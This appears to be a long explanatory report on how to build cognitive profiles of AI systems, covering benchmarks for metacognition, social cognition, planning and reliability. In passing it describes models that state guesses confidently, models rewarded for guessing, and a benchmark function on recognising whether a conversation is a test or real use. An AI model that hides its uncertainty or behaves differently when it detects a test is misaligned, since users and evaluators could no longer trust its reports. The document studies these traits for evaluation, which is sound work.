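Burnell and colleagues want every faculty score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. The main sources of uncertainty they name include task quality, construct validity and randomness in a system's outputs.

Task quality includes how clear the prompts are and how much the tasks vary. If every attention task were multiple choice, a system that handled this format badly would get a low attention score even if its attention were good. Answer keys may also be debatable, especially in tests of social cognition. The five people in *PsycheMME* disagreed with the key in about 15% of their answers. Some of these answers were presumably mistakes, but others may have been reasonable readings of the scene, so a system that always agreed with the key would not necessarily understand people better than the participants did.

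Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Contamination weakens it, as do tasks that require more than one faculty. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote two versions of an algebra test with the same mathematics, one in words and one in pictures. Successive models improved much faster on the version in words. A reasoning score based only on the picture version would partly reflect how well a system interprets images.

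A test may also measure different things in people and machines. In a digit-span test, a person hears a series of numbers once and has to remember them. A language model that receives the numbers as text can refer back to them while it writes its answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that standardizing a test for people makes the procedure reproducible, but does not establish that the test measures the same ability in an AI system. Even a precise percentile on such a test could therefore have little to do with the ability the test is supposed to measure.

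Scores are partly random because generative AI systems can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the score of the system from the earlier example typically varies by three points between runs. On the reasoning test, scores between 72 and 78 would put it anywhere from the 88th to the 96th percentile. On the attention test, scores between 83 and 89 would put it anywhere from the 0.1st to the 16th percentile. The attention percentile varies more because people's scores on that test are closer together.

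Researchers can reduce this noise by running each test several times and averaging the results. They can improve task quality with clearer instructions and more varied formats. But repeating a test does not correct it if it measures the wrong ability. Error from the human sample also adds uncertainty, which Burnell and colleagues do not list separately. An interval that covered only variation between a system's runs would therefore be too narrow.

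### Three hypothetical profiles

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with profiles of three invented systems. The system in panel A has significant weaknesses compared with the human sample; they describe such a system as scoring below the human median on at least one faculty. The system in panel B scores above the median on all ten faculties, though it may be only slightly above on some and far above on others.

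The framework's two descriptions of panel C disagree. The text places the system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, but according to the caption it outperforms everyone in the sample on all ten. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people would score higher than a system at the 99th percentile on each faculty.

The maximum is also a less stable standard than the 99th percentile because it tends to rise as researchers test more people. On the reasoning test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the 99th percentile is about 83 regardless of sample size, but the best score would typically be about 85 in a sample of 100 and 92 in a sample of 1,000. A system that scored 88 would probably beat everyone in the smaller sample but not in the larger one. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues call the maximum a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile and acknowledge that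 its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

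## Whether the tests a profile needs exist

Burnell and colleagues do not think the benchmarks available in March 2026 could reliably evaluate cognitive abilities. They require the tasks behind a profile to be targeted, held out, independently verified, and varied in difficulty and format.

### Five requirements for the tasks

A targeted task isolates one faculty, so a low score points to a particular weakness. Access to tools can prevent this isolation. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, its score reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

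Held-out tasks are meant to prevent contamination, and Burnell and colleagues worry about systems having seen strategies as well as answers. A system that has seen how to solve a puzzle no longer has to work out the method, even if it never saw the answer.

Private tasks are harder to check, because outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. An audit matters even more when the organisation behind a test also sells some of the systems being tested, as Google does.

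Tasks should range from ones that are easy for people but hard for AI systems to ones at the limits of human ability. A system's percentile depends on this range. If 90% of the human sample gets a perfect score on an attention test, a system with a perfect score outperforms only 10% of people. If the test is so hard that 90% of people score zero, a single correct answer puts a system at the 90th percentile or above.

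The quirks of a particular task can raise or lower scores, for people as well as AI systems. Each faculty should therefore have several tasks in different formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, text and images, and single questions and longer exchanges.

### Where the gaps are

Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, which is only one part of memory.

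The framework paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly announced the framework, they added executive functions to the list and said the gap was largest in these five areas. Neither list includes generation or reasoning.

### The Kaggle contest

Google launched a contest alongside the framework, with one track for each of those five faculties. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design a test and try it on leading models through Kaggle's benchmark platform. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Google promised to announce the results on 1 June.

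*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* is one entrant's account (2026) of a test for the executive functions track. The test measures planning through shift scheduling, in which a model assigns employees to shifts under constraints. OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, computes the best possible schedule, and the model's schedule is scored from 0 to 100 against it. This scale separates nearly perfect schedules from useless ones, which a pass-or-fail rule would treat the same.

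A program generates the problems, which have between 105 and 3,360 assignment slots. A week with three shifts a day and five positions per shift, for example, would have 105 slots. The average score across all models was 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The four best models scored as follows.

| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
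| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Of the four models, GPT-5.4 came second overall but scored lowest on large problems. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall but second on large problems. Newer models have since replaced some of the four, but the results still show that an average can hide important differences even within a single test of a single ability.

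The test may measure other abilities along with planning, even if it isolates planning from general reasoning, as the entrant argues. To produce a large schedule, a model also has to track many constraints and write out thousands of assignments without error, so the sharp drop could partly reflect attention, working memory or generation. A system that can run code could avoid the planning by calling OR-Tools itself. A human baseline would also be hard to collect, since few volunteers would fill 3,360 slots by hand.

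Another entry, Turn Bench, won a prize in the executive functions track. It consists of simple turn-based games in which the best strategy can change partway through. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.

In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal then changes. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building.

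In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must learn by trial which is effective against each opponent. One model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then spent several more turns confirming that the others were worse. By the time it committed to a plan, around turn 13, the game had reversed which creatures were effective, and the model did not explore again. The designer suggests that it lacked working memory and flexibility. The DeepMind taxonomy places both under executive functions, but a lost game does not show which of them failed.

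Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. This is good evidence that the rules are not the obstacle, but five testers are too few to show how human performance is distributed, and a game that almost everyone wins would not distinguish between people even with more testers. Anyone can play the games online, which makes them easy to inspect but also means their strategies could end up in future training data. The designer concedes that Turn Bench does not closely match real use and has not been shown to give stable results across different prompts.

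The same team entered the metacognition track. Its designer distrusts the obvious test of asking a model how confident it is, because the stated number may not influence what the model does next. Betting games could reveal its confidence indirectly. Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets zero if it declines to answer. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that answers is acting as if its confidence were at least that high. This inference assumes that the model aims to maximise its expected score, regardless of risk.

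### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests whether models can answer questions that are easy for people correctly every time. Few leading benchmarks measure this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Burnell also worked on the exam.

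The team started from AI failures that people had shared on social media. In a pilot set of 500, questions in broad categories such as logical reasoning often tested several skills at once, so the researchers divided the categories into 23 narrower abilities, 20 of which appear in the final exam. They then wrote new questions, each meant to test one ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would strike people as absurd.

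The exam groups its questions into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strictest scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly on all four attempts at each question.

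The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%. Under a stricter rule that required a correct answer every time, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict rule. Claude Fable 5.2, which had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index earlier that month, scored 73.7% under the strict rule, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

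Some drop is inevitable because 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success on every attempt at every question, it would complete only about 70% of the families (0.978 to the 16th power). It completed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a small share of the families, and it was very reliable on most of the others.

A profile built from single tries would not distinguish a system that always fails the same questions from one that fails unpredictably. Suppose one system always answers the same 97 out of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other three, while a second has a 97% chance of success on every question. Both average 97% on a single try, so both would have the same percentile. But the first would answer 97% of the questions correctly four times in a row, and the second only about 89%. The first system's failures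 are also easier to plan around, because they always occur on the same questions.

Averaging over more runs would not solve the problem, because it would only confirm that both systems score 97%. In the March framework, variation between runs is a source of uncertainty about a score, while Kelly and colleagues treat it as a property of the model that should be scored separately. A profile could report both average accuracy and consistency for each faculty.

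The difference matters most in long tasks. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) points out that small error rates compound over many steps. A model with a 97% chance of success at each step would have a less than 50% chance of completing 23 steps without an error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it is too pessimistic for a system that checks its own work.

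The best models would probably score higher than 85.8% on a random sample of everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that had caused at least one model to fail. The comparison with people is also incomplete. According to Faisal, four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. Selection affected the raters' average too, because the team kept only original questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly.

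A single-try profile based on these figures would place the best models above the average rater, even though the exam exists because models fail at such tasks. Finding out whether people are more consistent would require testing them repeatedly too. A person who sees the same question four times may remember their previous answer, so the variants would probably be fairer than exact repeats.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, although images appear in only 58% of the questions. More reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Both skills belong to perception in the DeepMind taxonomy, an area where the March paper had found useful benchmarks. Good benchmarks for a faculty can therefore still miss elementary weaknesses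 in it.

Google has kept 432 of the questions private and published the other 112. It is also running a second Kaggle contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### No complete profile so far

None of this work had produced a ten-faculty profile of a real system by early December 2026. The contest was for tests of one faculty at a time, and Humanity's First Exam uses its own categories and has four human raters instead of a representative sample. The closest alternatives, *A Definition of AGI* and *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, cover real systems but use their own schemes.

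Even if the contest produced a good test for each of its five faculties, a profile would still need suitable tests of perception, generation, memory, reasoning and problem solving, as well as an outside audit and a human baseline for the whole set.

Questions from Humanity's First Exam could supply part of the perception score, but not under the exam's current conditions. Kelly and colleagues tested each model without web search or code because they wanted the results to reflect the model alone, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. A system that can enlarge part of an image or run a program to count objects might score higher than its underlying model does on the exam's leaderboard.

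## Strong problem solving with weak metacognition or social cognition

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is much weaker at recognising what it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) recorded a 51% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so if the model did not know the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, it would guess wrongly on about 20 of them and decline to answer the other 20.

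A system with weak metacognition can score high on a mathematics benchmark because the benchmark counts only final answers. Suppose two systems each solve 97 out of 100 problems. One attaches a warning to its three wrong answers, and the other presents all 100 with the same confidence. Both score 97%. The score also does not measure social understanding, since a problem in number theory does not require working out what another person believes or wants.

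Problem solving and metacognition partly overlap. In the DeepMind taxonomy, problem solving draws on knowledge of which strategies tend to work, and a system that notices a mistake halfway through a proof can repair it. But a system can also avoid mistakes by being very good at mathematics, or catch them with a program that checks each step. These explanations are hard to distinguish using a test that the system has almost mastered. At 97.6% accuracy, 100 problems would produce only two or three wrong answers, too few to show whether the system can tell them from the right ones.

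FrontierMath covers only part of problem solving, which also includes algorithms, everyday problems and scientific discovery. On Lee's separate software engineering index, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1. The 97.6% score is therefore good evidence of strength in mathematics, but it does not measure problem solving as a whole.

### The parts of metacognition and social cognition

Burnell and colleagues divide each of the two faculties into three parts. The failures in the last column are invented examples.

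| Faculty | Part | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Knowledge | A system's own limitations, memory, ways of learning and habits | Offering to do something it has no tool for |
| Metacognition | Monitoring | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors, tracking progress in learning, recalling where information came from | Stating a guess as confidently as a known fact |
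| Metacognition | Control | Using this knowledge to correct errors or change strategy | Noticing an error and carrying on |
| Social cognition | Social perception | Facial expressions, tone of voice, body language | Missing that a caller is angry |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind | Other people's beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, expectations and perspectives | Assuming that a colleague knows about a change made in her absence |
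| Social cognition | Social skills | Following norms, cooperating, negotiating, persuading, deceiving | Pressing a customer who has already said no |

A system can be good at one part of metacognition and bad at another. In the Turn Bench farm game, Claude Haiku wrote that it had made a critical mistake but kept building the farm. Noticing the error is monitoring, and changing course would have been control. A single metacognition score would average the two.

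Burnell and colleagues say that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, which belongs to memory, and that metacognitive control sometimes counts as an executive function. Moving either one out of metacognition would change a system's metacognition score even if the system stayed the same.

### Two measures of confidence

Confidence is probably the easiest part of metacognition to measure. Researchers ask a system many questions, have it estimate the probability that each answer is right, and compare those estimates with whether the answers were right. They can make this comparison in several ways, and a system may score well on one measure and badly on another.

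Calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 81–90% and 91–100%. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

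Suppose a system answers 20 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to ten of its answers and gets seven of those right, a gap of 0.2. It assigns 60% confidence to the other ten and gets five right, a gap of 0.1. Each group is half the questions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated system would have an error of zero.

A system can have a calibration error of zero and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The system above got 12 of 20 questions right. If it had stated 60% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but those confidence ratings would not have helped a user identify the eight wrong answers.

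Type-2 AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and "type-2" means that the judgment is about one's own answer.)

For example, a system gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. These make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the system gave the same confidence every time, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5 at any accuracy, as long as there was at least one right and one wrong answer.

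AUROC does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so halving all five confidences in the example would leave it at 5/6. The table compares the two measures for four systems that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% on right answers, 20% on wrong ones | 0.50 | 1 |
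| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

The system in the third row has the worst calibration error, but its confidence ratings are far more useful than those of the system in the second row for choosing which answers to check. The second system's ratings are more useful for deciding whether to use a system at all.

### How well models' confidence separates right from wrong

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people on 13 tasks from experimental psychology, covering working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. The models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and have between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers adapted each task to text and took the human results from published studies.

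In one task, the models answered French questions with two options each and rated their confidence. The human data come from 181 people.

| | People | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.714 | 0.573 |

On average, the models were less accurate than people but more confident, though only 21 of the 54 models showed both differences. Their confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 47 models scored below the human figure on AUROC, which measures this ability.

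Hou and colleagues found that the average AUROC was still 0.108 below the human figure when they kept only the 30 models whose accuracy was reliably above chance. So the gap isn't due only to the models that barely did better than guessing on the questions, whose low accuracy could explain their poor confidence ratings.

The models seem to have had better information than their stated confidence reflected. When a language model writes an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The researchers reran 51 of the models and recorded the probability each gave to the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable data, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.763, slightly higher than that of people's ratings. The same models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.569 on the same questions. Within a typical model, the two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.16.

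The weakness is therefore mostly in how the model reports its confidence, and the surrounding software could partly correct for it. A system that displayed token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number would better show users which answers to check. Because the DeepMind protocol evaluates whole systems, such a system could earn a higher metacognition score than another built on the same model.

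Betting did not solve the problem of unreliable reports. In another task, models classified strings of letters by a hidden grammar and then wagered one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same wager. One of them, Gemma3 27B, classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always wagered one sweet. The researchers then labelled the two wagers A and B and repeated the task with the labels swapped. In this version, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, regardless of which wager it stood for. Only seven reliably chose according to the amount. The betting games that the designer of Turn Bench proposed would need the same check, because they might otherwise measure a preference for a label.

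Across the whole set of models, AUROC rose by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in size. In the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the average AUROC was only 0.026 below the human figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.140 below to 0.101 above. These larger models may therefore be worse than people, about equal or better. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so it is unclear whether the trend with size continues in the largest commercial systems.

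### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers could try to improve a model's confidence estimates directly, by training it to predict how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave their confidence before they answered.

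Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even on topics the researchers had left out of the training data. Part of this gain may come from a change in how the researchers collected the estimates. The untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the trained ones had an added component, called a probe, that calculated it from the network's internal activity. The trained models could no longer answer questions, so a working product would have to keep the original model as well.

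The trained estimates did not always track accuracy. On subjects far from the training data, they followed consistency, or how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. The researchers calculate it as

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is zero. If it gives one option 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. If that option is wrong, the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, but an estimate of that chance based on consistency would be high.

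When the researchers trained and tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on medicine, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong answer. When they trained and tested it on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But the confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on questions about medicine or science.

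Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to estimate how settled its answer is, which works for any subject, and how well it does on particular kinds of question, which does not transfer. Neither ability would help it detect an error it makes consistently in an unfamiliar field. Humanity's First Exam found that the best models' errors were concentrated in a small share of question families. Confidence based on consistency could warn a user about a question a system sometimes gets wrong, but not one it always gets wrong in the same way.

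People may share this weakness. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which human confidence in visual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. A system with this weakness might therefore not rank low against a human baseline, even though it could make serious mistakes as a result.

### Hallucination in the models of late 2026

Both studies used small models, and the newest commercial models have improved on a related measure, the hallucination rate. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 92%, so in the earlier example of 40 questions with unknown answers, it would have guessed wrongly on about 37, compared with about 20 for GPT-6 Astra.

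A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often. If it did this indiscriminately, it would also decline questions it could have answered, and its accuracy would fall. GPT-6 Astra was also slightly more accurate than its predecessor, so Artificial Analysis concludes that the improvement did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that the model is better at judging when to answer, although it may also have learned more facts, which could have made up for accuracy lost to some unnecessary refusals.

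OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its model's knowledge of its own limitations. In one internal test, GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The company's results table also lists related hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol.

Leading models differ in how much they know and how readily they guess when unsure. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but ranks third on the overall score, which penalises wrong guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall despite its lower accuracy, so it must make fewer wrong guesses.

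These results cannot be converted into calibration error or AUROC, because a decision to answer or decline is not a confidence rating. They also mix ability with tendency. A model may have a good internal signal of its uncertainty but guess anyway because its training rewarded guessing. The rate would then reflect the model's propensities, which Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate separately, more than its metacognition.

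### Beliefs, norms and social cues

Tests of theory of mind often use false-belief stories. In a typical story, a character puts an object in a box and leaves the room. Someone else then moves the object to a drawer. The character should look for it in the box, where she still believes it is, but a reader who tracks only the object will expect her to look in the drawer.

On the false-belief stories in CogBattery, people answered 98.3% of the main questions correctly, and the models averaged 77.2%. Larger models fell short of the human average much less often. Of the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, seven matched or exceeded it, and the other two brought the group's average below it. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got all 14 main questions right, depending on how the researchers arranged the stories and instructions.

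A harder task tests reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks, with up to seven levels of nesting. The models' accuracy fell less steeply than people's as the levels increased, but Hou and colleagues do not interpret this as better reasoning about minds. Only 28 models were reliably better than chance on the simplest control questions, and the accuracy of a model that guesses at every level would not fall either.

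*AwarenessBench* covers both metacognition and social cognition. It tests 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 cognitive functions in four equally weighted groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The 36 human participants answered a selection of 153 questions.

The best model scored a total of 66.8 on this selection, and the IT engineers, the strongest human group, scored 66.7. PhD students scored 65.8, high-school students 62.7, and the median model 57.9. However, the highest individual total in the appendix for the same selection is 64.7, for GPT-5-Thinking, which would put the best model below both the engineers and the PhD students. The two sets of figures may include different functions. In either case, a claim that the best model equals or surpasses people rests on a very small margin.

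Most models fell well short of humans in metacognition. The weakest human group scored 18.1% higher than the median model in metacognition overall and 50.6% higher in self-awareness. The self-awareness gap is less reliable because the researchers tested human participants on only one self-awareness function. They dropped two others from the human test, and they assigned every participant 100% for self-recognition after three people in a pilot answered all of its questions correctly.

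That remaining function, called knowledge boundary, also has a problem, because its score rises with a model's knowledge as well as its self-knowledge. A model gets credit if it answers correctly and says that it knows, or answers wrongly and says that it does not. A model that gets 95% of the questions right and always claims to know would therefore score 95% without ever recognising an error.

The metacognition group also combines three different tests. One scores calibration, and another gives a model a problem containing irrelevant conditions and requires it to list the conditions it used. The third is a questionnaire on which the model rates statements about itself from 1 to 5, so the result depends partly on how the model describes itself. Across the 18 models, the score for listing the conditions tended to fall as the overall total rose, so improvement in one part of metacognition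 does not guarantee improvement in the others.

Social awareness, which combines theory of mind, implied meaning, cultural norms and social cues, showed the opposite pattern from metacognition. The median model scored 26.9% higher than the best human group. The table gives scores on the full benchmark for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Metacognition | Social awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6 | 61.5 |
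| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | 29.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 37.5 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored near the top in social awareness but below Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, in metacognition. The two models could really differ in ability, or the metacognition tests could reward something else, such as a habit of giving moderate confidence ratings.

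The models' advantage over people in social awareness is doubtful. People answered only 40 questions, ten for each of the four social functions, so each question was worth 2.5 points. On the same questions, seven of the 18 models scored exactly 60, and the highest score was 67.5, a difference of three questions. The advantage also conflicts with the paper's finding that the median model beat people on only one individual function, recognising whether a conversation is part of a test or of real use, which is not a social function.

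The selection of questions may also have affected the comparison. For cultural norms and social cues, the researchers removed every question that three baseline models had all answered correctly. This made the test harder for models, but may have left a larger share of questions with debatable answers. One example asks for the best description of Kendall, a concertgoer whose shirt was torn off while crowd surfing. A person could reasonably choose any of the three options: someone who likes to party, embarrassed, or regretful about the shirt.

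As of September 2026, researchers had not directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, according to AGI Society. For Turing's Imitation Game, which tests human-like conversation, AGI Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models.

### Objections to the tests

A text version of a human task may measure something different from the original, as with the digit-span test. Another example is CogBattery's word-learning task, which uses a list of 16 words. People recalled an average of 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 words in each later round. The models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then did not improve. Their first score was high because the list stayed visible to them as text, so the results should not be read as superhuman memory combined with an inability to learn.

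This objection is weaker for confidence and false beliefs, because the human studies had used the same written questions that Hou and colleagues gave the models. Some differences remain, such as the answer format and the fact that each model answered each question only once, but these are much smaller than the difference between remembering a list and rereading it.

AwarenessBench largely avoids the problem by giving people and models the same questions. Its rules allowed participants to look up words with translation tools, so some may have been working in a second language. If so, they would probably have found questions about implied meaning and social cues harder than native speakers would, which might help explain the surprisingly low human scores.

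Another objection is that models may have seen the stories in training. Many of the social questions in AwarenessBench come from public datasets, and Hou and colleagues did not test for contamination. Contamination would usually raise a model's score, so it could explain why larger models did so well on false beliefs, but it cannot easily explain why smaller ones did badly.

CogBattery also includes true-belief stories, in which the character's belief about the object is correct, and the results on these offer limited evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had only learned to name the original location would do well on false-belief stories and badly on true-belief ones. On average, though, the models scored higher on true-belief stories (89.2%) than on false-belief ones (77.2%). Some of the larger models may still have recognised the particular stories.

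The models also answered only 29.6% of check questions on the same stories correctly, compared with 67.3% for people. A model's correct answer about a character's belief is less convincing when it cannot answer other questions about the story. But people also found the check questions difficult, so the models' low score may be partly due to the questions themselves.

The hardest objection to answer is that passing a story test does not require acting well with people. A false-belief story supplies every relevant fact, and the question makes clear that the reader should consider what a character believes. In a conversation, a system has to notice without prompting that someone is missing information, then decide whether and how to mention it. The stories do not test these social skills, and written stories cannot test the perception of faces or voices.

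If nearly all adults pass false-belief stories, the stories cannot distinguish tactful people from tactless ones. To support conclusions about behaviour, a social cognition score would need to come from tasks in which a system deals with people over several turns, with a rule for judging how well it does.

Confidence tests have a similar gap. Hou and colleagues point out that neither a model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities show whether it acts on them. For example, a model might report low confidence in a line of code and then run it anyway.

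### What each weakness could mean in use

Weak monitoring makes errors harder to find. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with 95% accuracy, and its user has time to check 200 answers. If the user checks the 200 with the lowest confidence, the number of errors they find depends on the AUROC, which measures how well the system's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Type-2 AUROC | Errors found, out of 50 |
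|---|---|
| 0.5 (confidence carries no information) | 10 |
| 0.573 (average model in CogBattery) | about 14 |
| 0.714 (people in CogBattery) | about 23 |
| 1 (perfect separation) | 50 |

The two middle rows assume that the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. Even with human-level confidence ratings, the user would miss more than half of the errors. A more accurate system could still be the better choice. At 99% accuracy, it would make only ten errors in total, fewer than the user of the first system would miss with human-level ratings.

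Weak metacognitive control would matter more when a system works alone. If the system detects an error but does not correct it, the error can affect every later step, and a person might never read the message reporting it. Weak metacognitive knowledge could lead a system to accept a task it should have handed to a person.

Weak theory of mind could cause trouble in ordinary office work. For example, an AI assistant might write to a supplier about "the new delivery date" when the team had changed the date in a meeting the supplier did not attend. The message could be accurate and still confuse the supplier. In a negotiation, the assistant might reveal the highest price its client would pay because it failed to consider that the other side did not know that price.

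Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether scores on these tests predict such failures. GPT-6 Astra's results are mixed. It hallucinated much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and did better on the long office projects in AA-Briefcase, but it scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. The models also differ in other ways. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have lost points by finishing too early. To isolate the effect of metacognition, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in little else.

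## Whether AI abilities divide into the ten faculties

A cognitive profile is useful only if a system can be strong in one faculty and weak in another. If models that reason well always had equally good attention, memory and social understanding, nine of the ten scores would repeat the tenth. An objection to profiles builds on this:

1. If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between AI models, ten scores add little to one.
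2. Studies of benchmark scores find such a dimension.
3. A single score is therefore nearly enough.

Several teams have found a dimension of this kind. Whether it makes ten scores redundant depends on what "most of the differences" leaves out.

### How one number can summarise many tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). The table shows the scores of five invented models on two tests.

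| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Sum | Mathematics minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 110 | −10 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 110 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 170 | −10 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 170 | +10 |

The two tests have a correlation of 0.8. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Here that is the plain sum, which accounts for 90% of the variance. The difference between the two scores accounts for the other 10%.

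The sum distinguishes A from C and C from E, but D and E have the same sum, even though D is better at coding and E is better at mathematics. Someone choosing between D and E would need to know the difference between each model's coding and mathematics scores, which accounts for 10% of the variance in the full sample. If D and E were the only models in the sample, that difference would account for all of the variance.

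When K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

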